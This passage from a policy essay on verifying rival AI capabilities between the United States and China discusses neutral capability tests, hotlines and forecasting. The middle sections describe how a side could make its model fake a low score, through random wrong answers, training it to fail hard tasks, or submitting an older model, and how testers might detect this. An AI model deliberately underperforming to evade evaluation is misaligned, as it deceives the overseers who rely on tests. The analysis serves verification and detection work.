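Even full access might not produce agreement. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. A panel should therefore publish its members' separate estimates along with any joint estimate.

A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis begins. Regular test calls and named staff would help. An alert could still be false, since a government that had ordered a cyberattack might claim that an AI system had malfunctioned.

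In Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader could hand over discoveries in instalments and stop if it found that the laggard was still racing. A laggard that cheated would then gain at most a few instalments. But because only the laggard receives help, each side would have a reason to look weaker than it is, which would make capability tests less reliable.

### A test that both sides may want to fail

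Suppose the United States and China each submit their best unreleased model to a neutral body, which tests it on 400 secret tasks. A high score is good evidence that a model is capable, because faking one is much harder if nobody has seen the tasks in advance. A low score may mean only that the model or its owner held something back, since a side might want to appear within a limit on capabilities, persuade its rival to relax, or qualify for benefits meant for the side that is behind.

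A test of a rival's AI can confirm a country's fear but do little to relieve it if the rival might fake a low score. Suppose country A thinks country B's best model is equally likely to be strong (able to solve 70 percent of the test's tasks) or weak (able to solve 50 percent), and that B would fake a weak result 60 percent of the time if its model were strong. If the model scores 70 percent, A knows it is strong. If it scores 50 percent, A's estimate of the chance that it is strong falls only from 50 to 38 percent. If better checks cut the chance of faking to 10 percent, the same low score would reduce A's estimate to 9 percent.

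Testers could catch crude faking by looking at which tasks a model fails. Suppose a test has 200 easy tasks and 200 hard ones, and B's strong model can solve 98 percent of the easy tasks and 42 percent of the hard ones. To lower its overall score to 50 percent, it gives wrong answers to two in every seven tasks it could solve, chosen at random, which leaves it with 140 easy tasks right. By the formula that CAISI uses, a model that was really that weak overall would get about 180 easy tasks right and do much worse than B's model on the hard ones, a difference far too large to be luck.

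B could instead train its model to fail mainly on hard tasks. Testers with access to the weights could respond by training the model a little more on correct answers. In experiments in 2024, a few good examples were often enough to restore abilities that researchers had trained models to hide. But B would have to let the testers modify a copy of its most valuable model, presumably on a sealed machine that both sides guarded.

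B could most easily cheat on a capability test by submitting an older model that really is weak. That model's answers would not reveal the deception, but a later release might. If B released a much stronger model two weeks after the test, and had given no notice of a large training run since, A could infer that B had held the model back. Capability tests are therefore more reliable when combined with notice of training runs. Even then, A would discover the deception late, or never if B kept the stronger model secret. Interviews with staff might reveal the deception sooner.

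The threat of exposure might also deter B. If B gains 1 from faking successfully and loses 4 if caught, it should fake only if it thinks the chance of getting caught is below 20 percent. The two sides can make getting caught worse for B by agreeing on a penalty in advance, such as the loss of shared discoveries.

Even an honest test could cause trouble by showing both sides that the race is close, as scores of 72 and 70 percent would. In some models of AI races, this leads them to take less care. The testers could instead publish only whether each AI system had reached a danger level, such as being able to take over a well-defended network. Two failures would then reassure both sides without showing who was ahead. But a side that wanted to hide its progress might have its system fail on purpose, so withholding the scores makes sense only if the testers have good ways to catch this.

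### What one government can do

A government can improve its own estimates without its rival's help. It could publish the likely figure and the worst case separately, each with a probability. An American agency might report that China's best unreleased model is most likely six months behind, with a 10 percent chance that it is less than two months behind. A politician could still quote only the two-month figure, but anyone could look up the full estimate. METR's estimate of "about twice", with 1.3 and 3 as plausible alternatives, was more informative than Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2".

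Publishing estimates would also show the rival how others judge its progress, giving it a chance to correct a mistake. But a rival that was cheating would learn whether its deception was working. An agency could limit that risk by publishing its figures without its sources.

Officials could also commission competing estimates. Team B, the outside panel of 1976, shows how this can go wrong, because its members all leaned towards alarm. A fairer contest would have one team argue that the rival is further ahead than the official estimate and another that it is further behind, both using the same evidence. Each team would have to name something analysts should see within six months if its estimate were right. A team that predicted a huge secret training run, for example, might have to say how much unexplained power demand it expected, and where.

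Scoring past forecasts would show which analysts deserve attention. Suppose an agency gives ranges that it expects to contain the truth 80 percent of the time. About four of every 20 forecasts should then miss. If ten miss, the ranges are too narrow. If nine of those ten miss because the rival turned out weaker than forecast, the agency probably tends to overestimate the rival, since luck alone would produce such a lopsided split only about 2 percent of the time. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because one mistaken assumption about a rival can spoil several forecasts at once.

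The same records would also show when forecasters had underestimated progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one, according to Mowshowitz. An agency that made four forecasts a quarter would need 15 months to collect 20, so if it started only when a one-year pause began, the pause would end before it had a useful record.
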